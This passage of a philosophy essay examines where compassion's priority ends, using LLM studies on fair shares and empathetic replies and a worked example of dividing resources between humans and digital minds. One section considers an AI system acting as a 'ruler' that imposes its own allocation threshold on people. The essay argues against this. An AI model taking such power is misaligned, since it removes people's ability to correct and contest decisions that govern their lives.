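The two questions are different, because a person can find a share acceptable and still prefer someone else's. The people in the study and the small model Phi-4-14B seem to have drawn this distinction. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model tested, hardly did. It found a share acceptable about as often as it chose to keep it, as if only the best available share were enough. An adviser with that idea of enough might set the compassion threshold very high, which would extend absolute priority to people who are already doing well.

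When participants knew how the other pirates valued each share, some could make swaps that left both pirates at least as well off. People made these swaps in fewer than half the cases where they could, while all the models made them in more than 80 per cent. A substantial fraction of people also made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most of the models never did.

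The results do not show that the models lack compassion, because each model played a pirate with a share of its own, and an impartial spectator has no share. The cases also did not mention need, so a compassionate judge had nobody to worry about. Han and colleagues recommend that future studies test models as impartial observers.

They also trained two of the models further on the human answers to bring them closer to people. Phi-4-14B improved on the questions about acceptable shares, but it did so by giving the most common human answer whether or not the share was fair. A system that learned about compassion this way would at best show where most people's compassion ends, and Crisp never thought most people's compassion was the right guide.

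### Kind replies

Language models do much better when judged on whether they sound compassionate. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants in all. Participants read short first-person accounts of an experience, each with one reply by a person and another by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. They rated the AI replies as more compassionate and preferred them, even when the human replies came from trained volunteers on a crisis line in Toronto, and even when participants knew which replies came from AI.

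Studies of medical advice have found much the same. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 review, covers eight studies that measured empathy, and the AI replies generally did at least as well as the doctors'. In one study, clinicians compared answers to 195 questions that patients had posted online and rated 45.1 per cent of the chatbot's answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6 per cent of the doctors'.

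None of this is evidence that a model would put the compassion threshold in the right place. Half of the ten experiences that Ovsyannikova and colleagues used were happy. A reply scored well if it seemed compassionate, reflected the writer's emotional state and didn't sound impersonal. By that measure, a warm note to someone at 90 who has just had good news can be as compassionate as a note to someone at 5. Crisp would call the concern for the person at 90 benevolence rather than compassion. A system that wrote kindly to everybody would not show where the spectator's compassion ends, because it would seem compassionate towards people at every level of welfare.

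A kind reply to one person also takes nothing away from anyone else, but the threshold for having enough matters when two people need the same thing and only one can have it. A system might write beautifully to both and then help the one who described her troubles more movingly. A better test would be to have it divide a fund among the people who wrote in, and see whether the money went to the people who were worst off or to whoever wrote the most moving letters.

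An AI has the advantage that its compassion need not fade from fatigue. Ovsyannikova and colleagues note that empathy takes effort, and that people in caring jobs may hold it back to avoid burning out. A language model's hundredth reply can be as caring as its first. This leaves open whether there is ever a good reason for compassion to fade.

### Handing over the decision

Even a reliable adviser might do harm if people stopped thinking for themselves. Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* argues that Smith's spectator has to be internal, because we learn to judge by making the effort to see our own conduct as others would. Someone who asks a chatbot instead skips that effort, and people who did this all the time might be able to receive moral judgements but no longer make them. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports that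 similar worries have led some scholars to say an artificial adviser should encourage its users to reflect on their dilemmas instead of deciding for them.

This objection is more convincing for decisions about how to live one's own life than for decisions about how to distribute things to others. Patients waiting for a kidney care more about whether the hospital chooses fairly than about whether its committee grows wiser by choosing. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) uses kidney allocation as a test case for an AI that would help people correct their own ignorance, confusion and bias. If such an AI led to better choices, refusing its help for the sake of the committee's character would be odd.

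The committee would still need good judgement of its own. We can't check an AI system against the spectator, so we rely mainly on people to notice when a badly placed threshold gives results that seem wrong. They will be worse at noticing this if they are out of the habit of making such judgements. The patients therefore have an interest in the committee's moral skills.

Making the AI system a ruler would be a further step. Smith warned against the "man of system", who arranges people like pieces on a chessboard and forgets that each has a will of its own. Cosmos Institute sees the same danger in AI that promises to organise society for the best. A human government could make this mistake too. Knowing where the threshold is doesn't give anyone the right to impose it, and asking a model what a community would think is not the same as consulting the community. Neuman says a language model can't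 make a distribution legitimate by recommending it, and that the people affected must be able to correct and contest its output.

Absolute priority makes a ruler's mistakes especially serious. If the threshold should be 30 and the ruler puts it at 25, people at 27 lose all their priority. Human committees in different places would probably set different thresholds, and someone who got too little from one could point to a more generous one. Han and colleagues warn that if many AI systems inherit the same rule, they may refuse the same allocations everywhere. People at 27 would then lose their priority wherever they lived.

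## Whether compassion for humans would stop at bare comfort

A ruler that set the compassion threshold at bare comfort would keep every human fed, warm and free of pain. It could then give everything else to beings that gain more from it. With nobody suffering, would a compassionate spectator still want more for the humans, or would benevolence be the only reason to give them more?

If only benevolence were left, humans would lose their priority over beings above the threshold. Humans who need a lot of resources for each unit of welfare would then often lose out.

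### The case for stopping at comfort

We usually feel compassion for people because something is wrong. *Pity and Compassion as Social Virtues* describes both emotions as responses to the needs of others. In its rough account, compassion means recognising that someone is suffering, feeling distress at it and wanting to relieve it if possible. A life of bare comfort has no suffering to recognise, so it is hard to see how compassion would begin.

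Some of what Crisp says supports the view that compassion for humans would stop at bare comfort. He ties compassion to a lack, and someone with good food, a warm home and a doctor nearby lacks nothing she urgently needs. She might enjoy owning a piano, but we don't normally feel compassion for people because they have no piano.

If compassion stopped at bare comfort, benevolence could still lead the spectator to help her. The philosopher Alfred Archer reports that by 2008 Crisp had come to doubt the value of sharing in other people's suffering, and preferred rational benevolence as the main motive of a virtuous person. A benevolent spectator would be glad for her to have the piano, but a spectator who is only benevolent would give it to someone far better off who would enjoy it slightly more.

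This case ties compassion too closely to suffering, since we sometimes feel compassion for people who are content. Almost everyone would feel it for Bertrand Russell after the stroke that McMahan imagines. But Russell has lost a great deal, unlike someone who has only ever been comfortable. So the case for stopping at comfort still holds unless we also feel compassion for people who lack good things they never had.

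### Poor people who have all they need

Crisp argues that compassion doesn't end once people have what they need. In his example, most people in a society are very wealthy and flourishing, while a smaller group is very poor but has everything its members need, including things that go beyond basic needs. He thinks compassion would still favour moving at least some resources from the rich to the poor, even if the poor spent them on things nobody could say they needed.

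Someone could reply that people need whatever a compassionate spectator would want them to have. Crisp points out that this leaves the original question unanswered, because we would still have to find out where compassion ends.

A weakness of the example is that the poor group lives among much richer people, so we may be reacting to the gap rather than to the group's poverty. Cholewa found that his view of the Beverly Hills case changed when he put the two groups in separate worlds, and we can do the same here. The poor group would have a world to itself, with the same homes, food and health as before, and the wealthy would live in another. A god could drop a load of pleasant but unneeded goods on either. If we no longer prefer the poor group, we were responding to the gap, and Crisp doesn't accept that gaps matter in themselves.

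Much depends on how poverty affected these people. Living among the very wealthy, they may have had to take orders from rich employers, or felt ashamed when their children couldn't join in with others. These real losses of welfare would disappear in a world without rich people. If the poor group merely owned less and otherwise lived well, many readers will find little to feel compassion for once the wealthy are gone.

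For the example to work, the poor group must therefore lack something that isn't a need but whose absence makes their lives worse. Crisp doesn't say what that is. He puts the threshold at a sufficiently good life, and he suggests that about eighty years of high-quality life would be enough for any being, which implies that he wants more than comfort. To judge whether he is right, we need to look at a life that has comfort and very little else.

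### What a comfortable life might be missing

Imagine a contented woman called Nora who lives to eighty in a clean, warm flat. She eats well, is rarely ill and spends most days on films and games she enjoys. She chats with her neighbours but is close to nobody. She has never finished anything she found difficult. A housing office decides where she lives, a scheduling program plans her weeks, and nobody has ever asked whether she would like to change either.

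A hedonist, who thinks welfare is the balance of enjoyment over pain, will find little wrong with Nora's life. Close friends and hard-won successes might have given her pleasures that films don't, but a hedonist values them only for those pleasures. On this view, if better films would please her just as much, she has no special reason to want a friend. John Stuart Mill was a hedonist who thought it better to be a dissatisfied human than a satisfied pig. Someone who agrees with him could say that Nora is missing the better kinds of enjoyment, but would still have to say how much of them a human needs to have enough.

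On a desire account, how well Nora's life is going depends on what she wants. If she longs for a friend or wants to choose her own work, her life is going badly in a way that her comfort hides. A spectator who imagined being in her position would notice this. If she wants only what she has, all her desires are satisfied.

Shulman and Bostrom describe an extreme version of this contentment, in which designers create a digital mind whose preferences are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that there be at least fourteen stars. If the spectator's compassion ended once all of someone's desires were satisfied, this mind would have enough from the start. A government could also bring its citizens up to the threshold by teaching them to want less, which might cost almost nothing.

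Crisp can avoid this result because he thinks the number and complexity of a being's desires matter. A mind that cares only about fourteen stars could then have everything it wants and still have low welfare, and so could Nora. Others would count only desires that are reasonable or that people endorse on reflection. One could also ask what Nora would want if she had ever had a close friend or planned her own week. These changes all make it easier to say that something is missing from her life, but they also move away from what she actually wants.

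On an objective-list account, things like knowledge, friendship and achievement make a life better even for someone who doesn't care about them, so Nora is missing most of what makes a life good. This is the clearest reason to think compassion would continue beyond comfort.

But some goods on the list have no obvious upper limit. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that digital minds might have more and deeper friendships than humans can, and keep them for far longer. Such minds might also pursue ever more elaborate projects without losing motivation. Compared with these minds, every human would lack a great deal. We can use the list to identify what Nora lacks, but we still have to decide how much of it would be enough.

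Requiring difficult achievements can also exclude people unfairly, because some people who are happy and deeply loved would never have enough. Davies (2023), in *What Do ‘Humans’ Need?*, argues that thresholds based on universal goods are either too low or fail to accommodate people with significant cognitive disabilities. Dropping the achievement requirement would bring Nora closer to having enough too. Davies notes that some sufficientarians rely instead on what people think of their own lives. Nora thinks well of hers, so their approach would probably put her above the threshold.

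Hassoun's test, whether reasonable and caring people would be content to live a certain life themselves, gives a less favourable result. Many of them would refuse to live Nora's life, and her lack of any say in it might trouble them most. It is easy to believe that a hermit with the same comforts, no close friends and no achievements has enough, if the hermit chose to live that way and could leave tomorrow.

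If the spectator would feel compassion for Nora and not for the hermit, it must be because only the hermit has a say, since the two are alike in friends, achievements and comfort. Crisp judges whether people have enough by their welfare, so he would have to count having a say as part of welfare. An objective-list account easily allows this, but a hedonist could count having a say only if it made the hermit's life more enjoyable.

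### A comfortable day and a comfortable life

Nobody who watched Nora for one afternoon would feel compassion for her, because she is drinking tea in front of a film, as many flourishing people do. It takes many years to see what is missing from her life, so a spectator who looks only at how people are faring now would probably stop feeling compassion for them once they had bare comfort.

In his Cinema Ticket case, Crisp looks beyond the present and favours Poor, who is always at 10, over Rich, who is at 10 only today. Suppose that Nora and a celebrated violinist are both at 40 today, but the violinist's life as a whole is at 90 and Nora's is at 40. If a life at 40 is below the threshold and the ticket would do them equal good, then by similar reasoning the spectator should give it to Nora.

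Crisp gives less weight to whole lives in his Painful Death case, where he would relieve Rich's agony even though Poor's life as a whole is much worse. By the same reasoning, if the violinist were in terrible pain one day, she would take priority over Nora that day.

A spectator could judge a day and a life by different thresholds, and bare comfort might be enough only for the day. This fits many of our reactions. Someone who spends a comfortable but empty month recovering from an operation doesn't need compassion for the emptiness, but someone who will spend eighty years that way might.

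Crisp doesn't propose two thresholds, and using two would require a further rule for cases where they conflict. Suppose we can either relieve an hour of the violinist's pain or pay for a course that would help Nora make friends and find work she cares about. The violinist is badly off now, while Nora is badly off over her life as a whole. If both have absolute priority, that priority can't decide between them, and Crisp gives no way to weigh an hour of pain against a life that is going badly overall.

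He does say in a note that it may be reasonable for someone to avoid severe suffering now even if this makes her life less valuable overall. That gives some support to helping the violinist. But Nora would be giving up part of her future to relieve someone else's suffering, not her own, which is harder to justify to her.

### A thousand humans and a billion units

An invented example shows how much it could matter where the threshold is set. A thousand humans and a group of digital minds must divide 1 billion units of resources. The digital minds are already at a welfare level of 1,000, and they would gain one unit of welfare from each unit of resources, however much they already had. A human who gets nothing has a welfare level of 1 and will soon die. With 100 units, a human can live in bare comfort, like Nora, at 40. With 1,000 units, a human can have a rich life at 90, with close friends,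 difficult work that succeeds and a say in how to live.

Bare comfort for all the humans takes 100,000 units, or 0.01 per cent of the total, and rich lives take 1 million, or 0.1 per cent. The table shows what happens if humans have absolute priority up to the threshold and the remaining units go wherever they add most to total welfare.

| Threshold | Resources for the humans | Left for the digital minds |
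|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 100% |
| 40, bare comfort | 100,000 units | 99.99% |
| 90, a rich life | 1,000,000 units | 99.9% |
| Above any level humans can reach | Whatever still gives them a nontrivial gain | Whatever remains |

Without a threshold, the humans don't even get comfort, because a hundred units would raise one of them by 39 but the digital minds by 100 in total. Shulman and Bostrom call beings that are superhumanly good at turning resources into well-being "super-beneficiaries". They conclude that on a simple utilitarian view, if such beings already existed, we ought to give them all our resources and let humanity perish once we were no longer useful.

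If the threshold is 40, the humans get only comfort. Giving them all rich lives would take another 900,000 units of resources and add 50,000 units of human welfare. The same resources would add 900,000 units of welfare for the digital minds, eighteen times as much. Out of benevolence, the spectator would gladly see the humans flourish, but would never give them the resources to do so. Benevolence can take over from compassion when only humans could benefit, but it does very little for them when super-beneficiaries can always gain more.

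A prioritarian could reach the same result without a threshold. Suppose, as before, that a unit of welfare counts for 1 + 100/*n* for someone at level *n*. Raising a human from 1 to 40 then counts for about 464, while the 100 units of resources this takes would give the digital minds a benefit that counts for only about 110. Raising the same human from 40 to 90 counts for about 132 but takes 900 units, which would give the digital minds a benefit that counts for about 990. With these weights, humans would get comfort but not rich lives, even though they would still have some priority over the digital minds.

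With a threshold of 90, all the humans get rich lives, and the digital minds still have 99.9 per cent of the resources. This is an attractive outcome, but it takes so few resources only because there are so few humans. If there were a million, bare comfort would take 10 per cent of the resources and rich lives would take everything. Nor is the small share needed evidence about where compassion ends. A spectator who has no compassion left for someone at 40 won't regain it just because raising her to 90 would take few resources.

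Suppose that the best possible human life is at 101 and the threshold is 150. No human can ever have enough, so every nontrivial gain available to a human has absolute priority. Suppose also that another 900,000 units each would raise the humans from 90 to 92, perhaps by paying for medical research that gave them a few more good months. Crisp treats a gain of two units of welfare as nontrivial in one of his examples, so the humans would receive 901 million units, more than 90 per cent of the total. The last 900 million would raise their combined welfare by 2,000 units, while the digital minds could have gained 900 million.

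With a threshold of 150, the humans could keep taking resources until they had used up nearly everything, even when the only gains left to them were trivial. This reverses Robert Nozick's well-known objection that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to a "utility monster", a being that gains enormously more from each sacrifice than others lose. The humans' case is also a severe example of Benbaji's objection that a threshold can be too high for people below it to have absolute priority.

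Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise that doesn't rely on a threshold, such as giving 99.99 per cent of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. They say that for a utilitarian who cares about total welfare, this split is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it at least 90 per cent as desirable as having everything themselves, because digital minds could make the world much richer.

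In the invented example, 0.01 per cent pays only for bare comfort. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a future with many orders of magnitude more wealth than today, where the same share would pay for far more. The value of a fixed share also grows with the total, whether or not humans already have enough. Shulman and Bostrom defend the compromise because it guards against moral mistakes, respects different moral views and reduces conflict. None of these reasons depends on compassion, so humans might keep rich lives even if the spectator's compassion stopped at comfort.

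### Digital minds that are only comfortable

The digital minds in the example are all far above the threshold, which may be unrealistic. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that Shulman and Bostrom seem to conflate two ways of outweighing human interests. One digital mind might gain more from resources than any human could, or a great many digital minds might gain more between them. The difference need not matter to a utilitarian who counts only total gains, but it matters a great deal to a compassionate spectator, because a single mind at 1 million has more than enough, while a million minds at 40 may live much as Nora does.

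Suppose instead of the minds at 1,000 there are 10 million digital minds at 40. Each could rise to 90 with nine more units of resources, while a human at 40 would need another 900. If the threshold is 40, all of them have enough, and total welfare favours the digital minds. If we raise the threshold to 90 to help the humans, the digital minds fall below it too. The resources needed to give one human a rich life could do the same for a hundred digital minds, who are just as badly off and would gain just as much. Below the threshold, Crisp's principle gives more weight to larger groups, so the digital minds get priority.

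This example has enough for everyone because raising all 10 million digital minds takes only 90 million units. But digital minds can multiply much faster than humans, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that unchecked copying could make the demand for support effectively insatiable. If another 10 million minds at 40 appeared every week, there might never be anything left to raise the humans above comfort. A threshold of 90 would give humans priority over beings above it, but not over a steady supply of newcomers below it.

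Shulman and Bostrom find a similar problem with a universal basic income. If humans and fast-multiplying digital minds all received the same payment, it would eventually fall below what a human needs to survive. If the payments were meant to do everyone equal good, they would go to the minds that are cheapest to support, giving a digital mind another year of life rather than a human another day. To avoid this, they think, a society would have to favour humans, restrict how fast digital minds reproduce, or do some of both.

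Some digital minds might deserve compassion even if every day of their lives went well. Shulman and Bostrom expect that economic pressure could lead people to delete older minds often and run newer editions on the same hardware. A mind might live for one week at level 90 and then be deleted, although it could have lived for centuries. A spectator who looked only at its present level would find nothing to pity. Judging whole lives strengthened Nora's claim against the violinist's, but here a spectator who did so might put saving the digital mind ahead of giving Nora a rich life, since she at least has her eighty years.

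Forecasts give some reason to expect large numbers of digital minds before very blissful ones. Shiller (2025), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, suggests that hundreds of millions could exist by 2050, though the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) estimated what share of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind is created, would be accounted for by minds with more than 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human.

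Sceptical participants thought that minds like these would require breakthroughs unlikely to come so soon, or that there would be little commercial reason to build them. Others doubted that welfare capacity grows in proportion to computing power, or that it even makes sense to speak of 1,000 times a human's capacity. Shulman and Bostrom note that if welfare grows more slowly than the cost of a mind, many small minds would produce more of it than a few giant ones. Humans might then compete with beings no better off than themselves.

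Humans could still claim rich lives for reasons other than compassion. Shulman and Bostrom consider the view that communities may favour their own members, much as states now do more for their citizens than for poorer foreigners. They advise caution because people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other groups of humans and abusing animals. The view also might not help all humans. Digital minds that worked as our advisers and assistants could belong to our communities more fully than human strangers on the other side of the world, or even than Nora, who is close to nobody.
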